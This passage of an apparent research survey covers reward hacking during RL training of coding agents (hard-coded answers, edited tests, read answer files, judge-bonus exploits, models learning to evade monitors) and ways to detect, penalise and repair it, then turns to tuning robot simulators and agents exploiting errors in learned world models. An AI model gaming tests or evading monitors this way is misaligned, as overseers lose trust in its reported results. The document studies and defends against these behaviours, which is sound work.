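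Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict eight training plans for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, and its ranking of the plans had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ranking. Using five real runs of a plan to predict the median of another five gave a larger error, 23.5%, because onset varies so much by chance. Both methods had zero error on one plan, probably because hacking never became dominant in it. Without that plan, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model.

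The researchers then used SimHack to choose among orderings of the same tasks. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with the four orderings they selected than with four ordinary ones. Hacking began earlier when the easy tasks came first. This fits the advantage calculation in Section 2, because an agent that has used up its easy tasks has fewer honest successes to compete with the exploits. Hacking also began earlier with more attempts per task, since a rare exploit was more likely to turn up.

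The hard-coding loophole also provides evidence on Section 2's question of whether an exploit takes over only if the agent can reuse it. Among programs that passed only the examples, clear hard-coding was much rarer than ordinary wrong solutions, which were fairly common. Hard-coding still came to dominate training. The agent could reuse it on any problem that showed its examples.

A later onset gives developers more useful training time, but the loophole remains. SimHack also needs earlier runs in which a detector has labelled the exploits, so it cannot warn of a kind of exploit that nobody has seen.

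### Finding the start in training logs

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which a language model judges the agent's answers. In their test system, CHERRL, a second judge adds a bonus for a feature that doesn't improve an answer, such as particular words or self-praise. They trained a model on eight combinations of feature and task set, and hacking took hold in six of them, at steps ranging from 68 to 478.

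The model tended to start exploiting a feature earlier if that feature was already associated with good answers. The researchers suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers that contain it. During the first 60 steps, the rewarded words were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, and hacking began at steps 91 and 116. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and hacking began at steps 460 and 478. A trial run of 200 steps would therefore have revealed the first loophole but not the second.

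Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the onset of hacking. It sees the prompts, answers, total scores and grading criteria, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what the shortcut is, measures how common it is at different steps and narrows down when it began to spread. The best version's estimate of the onset was off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which judged each step separately, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Hacking occurred in all six, so this comparison doesn't measure false alarms. The agent doesn't propose or make repairs.

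### Repairing the environment during a run

Lu and colleagues, who work at Tencent, combine detection with repair in a method called online environment repair. Each training step works as follows:

1. The agent makes 16 attempts at each of 16 tasks. The current verifier scores them, and exploits keep whatever reward they earn.
2. Detectors examine each passing attempt. They check whether it changed the tests, read data it should not need or interfered with how the verifier compares results. They also rerun its code in a clean sandbox.
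3. If the detectors find nothing, the program adds the attempt to a store of good solutions for that task. Otherwise it puts the task in a queue for repair.
4. The training program updates the policy using the unchanged rewards.
5. A repair model, Qwen3-32B, reads the exploit and the evidence and writes a patch for the environment. It can make seven kinds of change, such as locking the tests, moving exposed answers out of reach or adding test cases.
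6. If the patch passes three repair gates, the patched environment replaces the old one in later steps. If not, the repair model can try again, up to a fixed limit.

The method leaves the rewards unchanged because a model can learn to evade a monitor if being flagged reduces its reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* found this even with highly accurate monitors.

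The three gates are:

- The task is unchanged, with the same instructions, function signatures and existing checks.
- The exploit that triggered the repair now fails.
- The reference solution and the stored good solutions still pass.

The program can also copy structural changes, such as locked tests, to similar tasks, where the copies must pass the first and third gates. In the main run, 11 task-specific patches and 341 copies repaired all 256 tasks.

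The store of good solutions is a possible weakness. If the detectors miss an exploit, the program stores it as a good solution, and the third gate then rejects any patch that blocks it.

### Why a false alarm cancels itself

Suppose the task is the leap-year function from Section 1, and the detectors flag a correct solution because it ran too slowly in the clean sandbox. The repair model has to write a patch that makes this solution fail while the reference solution passes. But both solutions accept 2000 and reject 1900, so they will both pass any new test with the right expected answer and fail any with a wrong one. Every such patch therefore fails either the second gate or the third, and the environment doesn't change. The flagged solution also keeps its reward, so the false alarm only wastes some computation.

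This argument assumes that a patch which leaves the task unchanged will treat all correct solutions alike. But a patch might check something other than the answers. For example, a strict time limit could fail the slow function and pass a fast reference solution. The first gate might not catch this, because the instructions and old checks would still be in place. The KernelBench repair in Section 7 similarly passed the reference solution but rejected honest programs.

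The fixed list of changes, which does not include time limits, probably makes such patches less likely. In the two runs that Lu and colleagues audited, false alarms led to 448 repair jobs, and the gates rejected every patch. But the argument does not cover patches for real exploits, which can still be too strict (Section 7).

### How repair compares with the alternatives

The agent was Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. The researchers first fine-tuned it on 8,000 honest examples and 3,000 examples of hacking, then trained it with GRPO for 160 steps. The 256 tasks came in eight groups, each with a different weakness, such as tests the agent could edit or an answer file it could read. An attempt counted as a hack if it passed the task's tests but failed a separate hidden check.

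The researchers then gave each trained agent eight attempts at each of 120 new tasks whose loopholes were still open. Pass@8, the share of these tasks that the agent solved honestly at least once, was 24.2% before reinforcement learning.

| Method | Hacking during training | Hacking on new tasks | Pass@8 on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Removing flagged tasks | 44.6% | 89.4% | 21.7% |
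| Repair before training | 37.2% | 84.7% | 20.8% |
| Repair before training, with copying | 0.05% | 0.3% | 41.7% |
| Penalty: flagged attempts get 0 | 0.14% | 0.0% | 38.3% |
| Masking: flagged attempts are left out of the update | 0.23% | 0.1% | 40.0% |
| Online repair | 0.30% | 0.2% | 44.2% |
| Online repair, with copying | 0.06% | 0.0% | 46.7% |

Removing tasks failed because a single false alarm among 16 attempts was enough to remove a task. By step 55, 251 of the 256 tasks were gone.

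The penalty, masking and online repair used the same detectors, and all of them nearly eliminated hacking. The difference between 0.14% and 0.06% hardly matters in practice, and what the agents learned matters more. The penalty gave a reward of 0 to many correct programs that were too slow for the clean sandbox, and these outnumbered the actual hacks by more than ten to one. Masking avoided punishing them but left 18.2% of the groups with no differences in reward to learn from. Repair is therefore most attractive when the detector raises many false alarms. With a more accurate detector, a penalty might do about as well.

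The size of the advantage is uncertain because the researchers ran each method only once, with the same random seed. The agent trained with online repair and copying solved 56 of the 120 tasks, while the agent trained with the penalty solved 46. This difference is statistically significant (p = 0.015), but the test accounts for variation between tasks, not between training runs. In another run, with every patch delayed by 50 steps, hacking stayed at 0.38%, but Pass@8 was only 39.2%, about the same as with the penalty. Either early repair helps even when hacking is rare, or chance can shift these scores by several points.

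The results for repair before training also make timing look less important than copying. When repair before training included copying, it fixed 192 tasks, and hacking stayed at 0.05% even though the other 64 tasks were still exploitable. Lu and colleagues suggest that hacking could no longer spread from one group of tasks to another. A dedicated attacker, as in the hacker-fixer loops of Section 7, might also have found the weaknesses that the starting agent missed.

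The researchers also tested the agents on two kinds of loophole that were not in training, a hidden file of answers and an environment variable that contained the tests. The detectors flagged all 731 exploits of these loopholes, but they were designed to look for suspicious reads of files and environment variables, so the result is weak evidence that they would catch an exploit their designers had not thought of.

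The repair model was also eight times the size of the agent. But a company training its most capable model has no stronger model to write the patches. The results of Zeng and colleagues in Section 7 suggest that a weaker model can still help.

### Adding tests during training

The detectors described so far look for tampering and would miss a wrong program that passes weak tests. Lu and colleagues studied this fault on 32 other tasks, which were secure against tampering but tested only two or three examples. In one task, the correct answer for numbers such as 3, 7 and 15 is the largest divisor smaller than the number itself. The tests included only 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, so the agent learned to return 1 for every number of this kind, including 15, for which the answer is 5.

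To find such programs, another detector generates five new inputs from the task description and runs all the passing programs in a group on them. If two programs give different outputs, at least one must be wrong. The repair model then proposes new test inputs, and the reference solution supplies the expected answers. Over 60 training steps, this reduced hacking from 22.3% to 2.1%.

However, Pass@8 on new tasks was 35.0% both with this detector and with only the tampering detectors. As in the MBPP experiment in Section 2, removing false rewards had no detectable effect on ability.

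### When repair comes late

Lu and colleagues also tried online repair on an agent that was already hacking the training tasks in 88.3% of its rollouts. That rate fell to zero within two steps after repairs began. But after 80 steps of training with repairs, the agent still hacked the new tasks, where the loopholes were open, in 85.7% of its attempts. Its Pass@8 was 25.8%.

The sudden drop partly reflects how the researchers count hacks. They count an exploit as a hack only if it passes the tests, so repairing the tests lowers the count even if the agent keeps trying the same exploit.

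The GRPO formula may explain why the habit persisted. A repaired verifier gives an exploit the same reward as any other failure. If every attempt at a task fails, the rewards are all equal and the agent learns nothing from those attempts. The repair discourages the exploit only when another attempt at the same task succeeds, which may be rare for an agent that has mostly learned to cheat.

A penalty can avoid this problem by giving an exploit a lower reward than an honest failure. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a program that passes earns 3.5 points, one that runs but fails earns 0.5, and a detected exploit earns −2.5, as far below a failure as a pass is above it. In a group from Section 2 with one exploit and seven failures, the exploit's advantage is normally +2.65. It falls to 0 if the exploit gets the same reward as a failure, and to −2.65 with the negative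 reward.

Li and colleagues applied this to agents that already hacked in about 24% of rollouts. Their budget let them check only a third of the passing programs with a more reliable verifier, so they started with the groups that had the fewest passes, where an exploit's advantage is largest. Hacking almost disappeared within about ten steps in all three runs. On new problems with the loophole still open, it fell from 14.9% to between 0.1% and 0.3%. When they checked every pass but merely gave exploits the same reward as failures, hacking in the last ten training steps ranged from 1.4% to 21.1% across three runs.

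This suggests that a negative reward works better than repair alone once hacking is common. The two experiments are not directly comparable, though, because Lu and colleagues' agent was already hacking much more. A developer could also repair the task and give detected exploits a negative reward, but this would again punish correct work that was mistakenly flagged.

Other experiments also support penalties. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, tested several interventions in a coding environment where the agent could replace the tests and a medical chat environment that rewarded flattery. The best interventions performed about as well as training without the loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. According to the paper, results also vary between runs, which is another reason to be cautious about Lu and colleagues' single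 runs.

The penalty for cheating has to be large enough to outweigh the reward for passing. *hacktrace* (2026) describes a monitor that scores how likely a program is to be cheating, and subtracts a multiple of that score from the reward. Without a penalty, 82 to 91% of the passing programs cheated. Multiples of 2 and 10 reduced this to between 1 and 5%, but a multiple of 1 reduced it only to between 30 and 39%. A pass earns 1 point, so with a multiple of 1 or less, a detected cheat can still score higher than an honest failure.

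Some hacking can also be prevented before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (2026) removed examples of cheating from its fine-tuning data, and hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues deliberately included such examples, so their agent knew about exploits from the start. Filtering the data is a simple precaution, but it does not help with exploits an agent discovers for itself.

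## Tuning a physics simulator to real measurements

A robot simulator can be wrong because nobody knows the right value for one of its constants, whereas the developers of a software task already know the rule its verifier should enforce. The friction in a particular knee joint, for example, changes with wear and temperature, so someone has to measure it. Simulator tuning, which engineers call system identification, automates much of this work by adjusting the simulator's constants until its output matches recordings of the real machine.

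### The matching loss

Engineers first record the commands they send to a robot's motors and the motion that follows. A program then puts the simulated robot in the same starting state, replays the same commands and compares the two motions. Let xₜ be the measured state at step t, such as the angles of all the joints, and let x̂ₜ(θ) be the simulated state when the simulator uses the constants θ. The program looks for the θ that minimises

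L(θ) = Σₜ ‖x̂ₜ(θ) − xₜ‖²,

which is the sum of the squared differences over all steps. The list θ can include masses, friction coefficients, motor strengths and delays.

The length of each replay affects how well the tuning works. In *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025) cut their recordings into clips and restarted the simulation from the measured state at the start of each one. They tried clip lengths from 0.05 to 2 seconds. Short clips missed effects that build up over time, and the replay became unstable in long clips. A random mix of lengths worked best.

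### Searching for the constants directly

The simplest approach treats the simulator as a black box. A search program draws many sets of constants at random, simulates each one, and draws the next batch closer to the sets with the lowest loss. This takes a huge number of simulations, but a modern graphics card can run thousands at once.

In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) tuned a simulator of ANYmal, a 53 kg four-legged robot, with about 20 seconds of data. They held the robot's body in the air so that its legs could swing freely, and moved all the joints back and forth at increasing speed. The search fitted 49 constants: the inertia, damping, friction and angle offset of each of the 12 joints, and one delay for the whole robot. With 4,096 simulated copies running in parallel, such a search takes 10 to 24 hours on one graphics card.

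The researchers then trained walking policies in simulation and ran them on the real robot. The policy from the untuned simulator failed to walk forward, and a crane had to catch the robot. The policy from the tuned simulator walked at about 0.85 metres per second when the target was 1. A neural network trained to imitate the motors did equally well, but that method needs torque sensors and minutes of data. The tuning data included no contact with the ground, so the motors were probably the main source of error for this robot.

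Sobanbabu and colleagues tuned a simulator of the Unitree Go2, a smaller four-legged robot, while the robot carried a 4.7 kg load. The table shows errors on the real robot relative to those of a policy trained in the untuned simulator.

| Simulator used for training | Forward jump | Turning jump | Following speed commands | Tilting the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
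| Untuned, constants varied widely | 1.75 | 1.40 | 1.06 | 0.85 |
| Tuned to hand-chosen motions | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Tuned further to computer-chosen motions | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

Tuning to hand-chosen motions hardly helped with tilting, probably because those motions contained too little of it.

### Choosing which motions to record

To choose better motions, Sobanbabu and colleagues used the Fisher information, which measures how precisely a recording can determine the constants. It is approximately

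F = (1/σ²) Σₜ JₜᵀJₜ,

where Jₜ shows how much the next state would change if each constant changed slightly, and σ is the size of the random disturbances. The inverse of F gives a lower limit on the uncertainty of the estimates. A program simulated many sequences of walking commands and picked the one with the lowest total uncertainty, and the real robot then performed it. Because the program only chose commands for an existing walking policy, the robot was unlikely to do anything erratic.

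A low total can still leave two constants hard to tell apart. Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, explain this with an object whose position x changes according to

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + θuₜ − φvₜ,

where u is the push, v is the velocity and φ is the damping. If the estimate of φ is too high by e, the best-fitting θ is too high by e Σuv / Σu². Suppose the velocity is always half the push. An error of 0.1 in φ then produces an error of 0.05 in θ, and the two cancel exactly. Pushing harder doesn't help, because it increases both effects together. The engineer has to record some motion in which the push is large and the velocity small, and some in which the reverse is true.

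Shin and colleagues' method scores each constant by how much of its effect can't be reproduced by adjusting the other constants in any combination. It divides a ten-second recording into five parts and searches for motions that make each constant's effect distinct in at least one part. They tested it on simulated robots, whose true constants they knew. With 50 unknown constants on the Go2, the average error was 7.3% of the search range, compared with 10.3% for an earlier method by Sobanbabu and colleagues and 11.2% for ordinary walking commands. With 68 constants on the Unitree G1, a humanoid, the error was 1.3%, compared with 3.7% for the earlier method. An older criterion did better on a small quadcopter.

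The benefit was smaller on real hardware. On a Booster K1 humanoid, the new method reduced the error in predicting new motions by 14.4%, compared with 11.9% for ordinary commands and 10.0% for the earlier method. The researchers report that control improved only a little. They suspect that the robot's built-in sensors could not reveal enough of the constants.

### Keeping a range of plausible constants

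A single best θ does not show how certain the fit is. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018), by Yevgen Chebotar and colleagues, introduced a method called SimOpt that tunes a probability distribution over the constants. It repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy in simulators whose constants come from the current distribution.
2. Run the policy on the real robot and record the motion.
3. Run the same policy in simulators with different constants, and measure how far each motion is from the real one.
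4. Shift the distribution towards the constants that matched best, but only by a limited amount, because the comparison relies on a policy trained under the old distribution.

According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), SimOpt doesn't require measuring reward on the real robot. *BayesSim* (Ramos, Possas and Fox, 2019) estimated how probable each combination of simulator constants was, given the recordings. Training across these probable combinations worked better than training with values drawn uniformly from a range.

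### Using gradients

Direct search uses only a score for how well each guess fits the measurements. A differentiable simulator also computes gradients, so the program can adjust all the constants at once in a direction that should improve the fit.

In *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026) used this method to model a robot's motors from joint angles and speeds, without measuring torque. On new recordings, the average error in joint position was 7.54 milliradians (0.43 degrees). A model fitted to measurements from a motor test stand had an error of 14.20 milliradians, mainly because the stand measured the motor at steady speeds and the recordings contained rapid changes. In ten runs on a real walking robot, a policy trained with the new motor model travelled 46% farther on average than one trained with the default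 model, and turned off course 75% less. The walking test did not include the test-stand model or a direct search, so it is mostly evidence that tuning helps, rather than that gradients are the best way to tune.

*Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026) describes gradSim, which differentiates through image rendering as well as the physics simulation, so it can fit physical constants from video without measuring an object's position.

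Contact makes gradients less reliable. In simulators that treat contact as a stiff spring, *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) found that gradient errors grow with stiffness, impact speed and step size. If a simulated hand never touches an object, the gradient contains no information about how to bring them together. Gradient bugs like those PhyFu found (Section 4) could also send this kind of tuning in the wrong direction.

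Sobanbabu and colleagues also tried a gradient-based fit on the Go2. It reduced the error in the robot's predicted position by 2% but increased the error in its joint angles by 14%. They suspect the poor result came from the contacts, and also from fitting the constants in one simulator and using them in another. If the second explanation is right, the fitted constants partly compensated for quirks of the first simulator.

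### Learning a correction

Tuning can only adjust constants that the simulator has. If a simulator leaves out the slack in a gear, no friction coefficient will reproduce it exactly. A learned correction instead adds a neural network to the physics engine. (Simulators learned entirely from data are the subject of the next section.)

*Stochastic Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation* (2020) describes an early method, grounded action transformation, which changes the commands that reach the simulated robot. One network predicts what the real robot would do after a given command. A second network finds the command that would make the simulated robot do the same, and the simulator carries out that command instead. If a real joint moves only 8 degrees when told to move 10, the simulated joint gets a command that moves it 8 degrees. The agent then trains in the corrected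 simulator. *Reinforced Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2020) replaced the two networks with one trained by reinforcement learning, but tested it only on transfer between simulators.

In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to the G1. They recorded the robot performing athletic movements, replayed its commands in simulation, and trained a network with PPO to adjust the commands so that the simulated motion matched the recording. They then trained the original policy further in the corrected simulator and removed the network before running the policy on the robot.

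They first tested the method with a second simulator in place of the real world. After one second of replay, the simulated body was on average 81 mm from where it should have been. Tuning the constants reduced this error only to 78 mm, while the learned correction reduced it to 38 mm. However, the tuning tried only a limited set of values for the mass, the centre of mass and the motor-control gains, so it was a weak version of the direct search described above.

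Correcting all 23 joints on the real robot would have required more than 400 recordings, and two robots broke while the researchers were collecting data. They corrected only the four ankle joints, using 100 recordings. The average position error fell from 61 to 50 mm on a kick, and from 159 to 112 mm on a movement that the correction had not been trained on.

*TAM* (2026) points out that such corrections are usually tied to a particular policy, task or way of collecting data. But in *Contact-UAN*, Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a correction for the G1's motors on 6.5 minutes of real walking, and it also helped with other tasks. Running took 20% less torque, and the error in how hard the robot pushed or pulled fell by 43%. One likely reason is that the correction uses only each joint's recent movements and commands, and motors of the same type share one network, so it cannot easily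 memorise a particular motion.

Their jumping experiment is probably the clearest evidence that tuning can remove an exploit. Policies trained to copy a recorded jump worked on the real robot whether or not the simulator had been corrected. The researchers then rewarded the policies for jumping higher. The policy trained in the uncorrected simulator failed on landing, while the one trained in the corrected simulator jumped higher and landed safely. The researchers say this is consistent with the failed policy having exploited errors in the simulated motors.

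### How tuning can hide a bug

All these methods reward a match with the recorded motion, and a simulator can produce the right motion for the wrong reason. Suppose an engineer slides a block along a flat floor at 2 metres per second, and it stops after 0.51 metres. Friction slows the block by μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravity, so the stopping distance is

d = v² / (2μg).

With g = 9.81, this gives μ = 0.40. Now suppose a bug sets the simulator's gravity to 10.79, which is 10% too high. The tuning program doesn't detect the bug. It returns μ = 0.364, which reproduces the recording exactly, and reports a loss of zero.

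The flat test determines only the product μg. On a slope with angle α, the block slows down by g(μ cos α + sin α) on the way up and g(μ cos α − sin α) on the way down. The sin α term contains gravity without friction, so the two errors no longer cancel:

| Test | Real block stops after | Tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, 2 m/s | 0.51 m | 0.51 m |
| Flat, 3 m/s | 1.15 m | 1.15 m |
| Up a 20-degree slope, 2 m/s | 0.284 m | 0.271 m |
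| Down a 20-degree slope, 2 m/s | 6.0 m | Does not stop |

The upslope error is under 5%, which an engineer might attribute to measurement error. The downslope error is far worse. A block sliding down the slope stops only if μ is greater than the tangent of the angle, which is 0.3640. The fitted value before rounding is 0.3637, so with that value the block never stops. An agent trained in this simulator to deliver parcels down a ramp would learn something false about where they end up.

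More flat tests would not help. *Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) separates random errors, which come from disturbances in the data, from structural errors, which come from the model. Recording a thousand slides would reduce only the random errors, so the engineer would become more certain that μ is 0.364.

A probability distribution would help only if it covered gravity as well as friction. It would then show many likely pairs, all with μg = 3.92, and the engineer could see that the data cannot separate the two constants. If gravity is fixed at 10.79, the distribution narrows around the wrong friction coefficient. A learned correction could do the same damage less visibly, because it would have no coefficient to compare with a handbook.

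When Bjelonic and colleagues tuned a simulated motor to measurements taken with the real motor's built-in compensation software switched off, the fitted inertia was close to the value they had calculated from the parts. With the software switched on, the fit added the same extra inertia whatever the load. No such mass existed, but the simulator could reproduce the software's effect only through added inertia. On a whole robot, one hip joint's fitted inertia was about four times what the researchers expected from the motor alone, which they attribute partly to errors in the model of the leg. These fitted values were useful for training, but would become wrong if someone changed the motor software or corrected the leg model.

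Bjelonic and colleagues also had a version of the μg problem. If friction is ignored, multiplying a joint's inertia, damping and controller gains by the same number leaves its motion unchanged. They therefore fixed the gains at their known values instead of searching for them.

The starting state can also introduce errors. Fey and colleagues found that placing the simulated G1 just 2 mm too high roughly halved the force between its feet and the ground. A correction trained from that state would compensate for the bad placement, so they built an estimator that finds a starting position with realistic contact forces. *QuadVerse* (2026) describes a similar precaution for robots on rough ground. It replays recordings on a carefully matched model of the terrain, because on a flat floor the motor correction would compensate for errors caused by the terrain.

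### Testing on different motions

The standard way to catch a bad fit is to keep some recordings out of the tuning and check whether the tuned simulator predicts them. In Shin and colleagues' experiment with pushes and damping, both sets of recordings led to an almost perfect match, but one fit had the wrong constants, and the difference showed only when they tested a new motion.

The new motion has to change how gravity and friction combine, as the slope test does. A flat slide at 3 metres per second is new data, but the simulator with the wrong gravity still predicts it perfectly. Bjelonic and colleagues similarly tested their simulators with different controller gains. On a small robot, they also tested with sudden random movements after tuning with smooth ones.

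Another check is to fit the friction coefficient to each test separately. With gravity set to 10.79, the flat test gives a coefficient of 0.364 and the upslope test gives 0.331. The same block on the same surface can't have two coefficients, so something else in the simulator must be wrong. If the engineer also lets the program adjust gravity, fitting both tests together gives the correct 9.81. But measuring the upslope distance 5 mm too long would lower the gravity estimate by almost 4%.

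Statisticians have looked for ways to tune a simulator they know is imperfect. *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration* (2026) notes that minimising the error attributes all of the mismatch to wrong constants, and recommends estimating a separate error term along with them. But *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (2023) warns that the data often cannot separate this term from the constants, which is the same problem as with μg. For climate and other Earth system models, *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (2026) suggests leaving out measurements that the model can't match whatever the constants are. This keeps those measurements from distorting the constants, but the model stays wrong about whatever was left out. That seems risky for a training simulator, since an agent may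 reach the situations the model gets wrong.

Looking for bugs before tuning takes less work. Gravity is a known constant, so the energy check in Section 4 would have caught the error without any real recordings. That section's method for identifying a wrong constant from simulated data could also have pointed to it.

A tuned simulator is therefore most trustworthy near the motions it was fitted to, and how well it works for other motions depends on whether tuning found the true cause of the error. ANYmal's constants came from legs swinging in the air and still worked for walking. But when the researchers trained it to run, the simulated robot reached 4 metres per second and the real one only about 3. The real robot's battery could not supply enough current, and the simulator had no battery limit to tune.

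### Training across many simulators

In domain randomisation, the developer trains the agent in many versions of the simulator, each with different constants, instead of finding the right ones. A policy that works in all of them should also work on a real robot whose constants lie within the range used in training.

*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes a 2017 system that located real objects to within about 1.5 cm after training only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube by randomizing simulator settings over ranges that widened as the policy improved.

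Randomisation may be enough when the real system lies within the chosen range and the task doesn't demand great precision. It is also the natural choice for things that actually vary. Bjelonic and colleagues kept their robots' own constants fixed but varied the ground friction and added random pushes, because measuring a robot can't show what floor it will walk on.

The main drawback of wide randomisation is that it can make a policy too cautious. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a policy trained across very different conditions may choose actions that are safe in all of them but not especially good in any. On the Go2 robot, wide randomisation increased the error of the forward jump by 75%, although it helped with tilting the body.

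Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared the two approaches on a simulated pendulum. A second simulator with hidden constants played the part of the real system. Its mass was 2.0 and its length 1.5, while the developer's initial guess was 1.0 for both. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better:

| Training | Score on the hidden system |
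|---|---|
| Initial guess, no measurements | −771 |
| Wide range that includes the true constants | −749 |
| Constants fitted to 10 recordings | −344 |
| Constants fitted to 50 recordings | −337 |

Randomising the constants without measurements barely helped, even though the range included the true values. With any recordings at all, training at the fitted constants worked better than training across a range around them. Yet the constants fitted to 50 recordings still had more than half the error of the initial guess. Tuning can therefore produce a useful simulator without finding the right constants, as long as the task resembles the recordings.

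The comparison favours measurement because the two simulators used the same equations and only two constants were unknown. Rizvi and Tomar say that randomisation may help more when the equations are wrong. They cite a study by Valassakis and colleagues in which pushing the simulated robot at random worked about as well as a more complicated method that adapts the policy online. They advise measuring what can be measured and randomising the rest.

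But randomisation cannot remove a bug that is present in every version of the simulator. For example, the simulated spring in Section 4 gains energy at any stiffness and with any attached mass. Letting the throwing arm swing before the throw therefore earns the agent more reward in every version, and the agent will learn to wait. Good scores across a thousand versions might look like strong evidence that the policy will work on a real machine.

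Changing friction and masses from one attempt to the next might make some exploits unreliable, such as the hide-and-seek agents' trick of pushing a ramp through a wall at just the right angle. The experiments described here did not test this. For a bug like the spring's, the developer would have to vary the faulty part itself, for instance by using a different time-stepping method in some versions. But a developer who already suspected the time-stepping method could more easily fix it.

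## Correcting simulators learned from data

The learned corrections in Section 9 add a neural network to a physics engine, whereas a world model replaces the engine. Developers can correct a world model only by changing its data, its training or the way an agent uses it, because it has no faulty line of code to repair and no friction coefficient to tune.

### How small errors grow

To train a world model, developers first record the system they want to simulate. A network predicts the next observation from recent observations and actions, and training reduces the difference between the prediction and the recorded observation. When an agent trains inside the model, each prediction becomes the agent's next observation and also goes back into the network. Researchers call the resulting sequence an imagined rollout.

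After the first few steps the network works only from its own predictions, so its errors carry over. Suppose each step adds an error e and multiplies the existing error by a. After n steps the total is

e(1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹).

Suppose a learned simulator starts with no error, and each step multiplies the existing error by a and adds a new error e. After 100 steps, the error is 100e if a is 1 and about 2,610e if a is 1.05. If a is 0.95, the error never exceeds 20e. Whether a model amplifies or shrinks its earlier errors can therefore matter more than how large each new error is.

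Training affects whether small errors grow or shrink in a learned simulator. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) compared two kinds of world models of the four-legged robot ANYmal D. One-step models learned to predict one step ahead from recorded data, and eight-step models learned to predict eight steps in a row from their own output. The one-step models' error was 14% smaller than the eight-step models' after one step, but 2.6 times as large after 100 steps, or two seconds. Over those two seconds, a small error more than tripled in the one-step models and shrank by more than half in the eight-step models.

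The policy also affects which errors occur. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that imagined data follow the current policy, so errors build up along the paths the policy takes. If the model overestimates the result of an action, training makes that action more common. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows that random reward errors that average zero only make training noisier, but a world model tends to repeat its errors, like the faulty tests in Section 2.

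### The learned Doom game

Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent from Section 1 was an early clear case of an agent exploiting errors in a learned simulator. The agent had to dodge fireballs and was scored on the number of steps it survived, up to 2,100. The researchers trained their network on 10,000 recorded games of random play, and the network also learned to predict whether the player would die. Besides making fireballs fade, the agent found ways of moving that kept the monsters in the learned game from shooting at all. It could also read the network's internal memory, which probably made such tricks easier to find.

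The researchers made the tricks less reliable by adding randomness. Their network predicted probabilities for several possible next frames, and a setting called the temperature controlled how randomly the program chose among them. The table shows average scores:

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
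| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The agents with almost perfect scores in the learned game did no better in the real game than random play, which scores about 210, so they had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10 they did not need a trick, because the monsters never fired whatever the agent did. Raising the temperature made the monsters fire again, but at 1.30 the learned game was so hard that the agent learned less from it than at 1.15.

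The score in the learned game fell steadily as the temperature rose, so the researchers could discover that 1.15 was the best setting only by testing the agents in the real game.

### Accurate simulators and falling robots

Singh's audit shows that a good prediction score can mean little. Singh examined the Robotic World Model, which researchers at ETH Zurich developed for the ANYmal D robot. The model predicts 45 numbers, such as joint angles and body speeds, 50 times a second. The researchers had released a trained copy and a recording of 200 seconds of simulated walking, split into ten episodes with 10,000 rows in total.

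Singh rebuilt the network, confirmed that its outputs exactly matched those of the released code, and trained new copies on eight of the ten episodes. Copies trained on their own predictions had a joint-angle error of 3.4 degrees over two seconds on episodes not used in their training.

Singh then trained walking policies inside three rebuilt simulators and inside the released one, and tested them in a MuJoCo model of the robot. The ETH researchers' own policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes, so the test was possible to pass. The policies from the rebuilt simulators fell in all 80, while the policy from the released simulator fell in 10%. Inside the simulators, however, the three failed policies had higher imagined returns (3.79 to 5.13) than the one that could walk (2.07).

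None of the recording's 10,000 rows shows a fall, so the part of the model that predicts the end of an episode had no example to learn from. In the rebuilt simulators, at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall. Even when Singh supplied the true motion leading up to a fall, the simulators predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases. A policy could therefore move in a way that would topple the robot and keep collecting reward.

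Testing on held-out recordings could not expose this, because those recordings show the same competent trot on the same flat ground. They test how well a simulator predicts a robot that walks properly, but an agent in training tries many other movements. The failed policies ended up 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as the ETH policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy from the released simulator.

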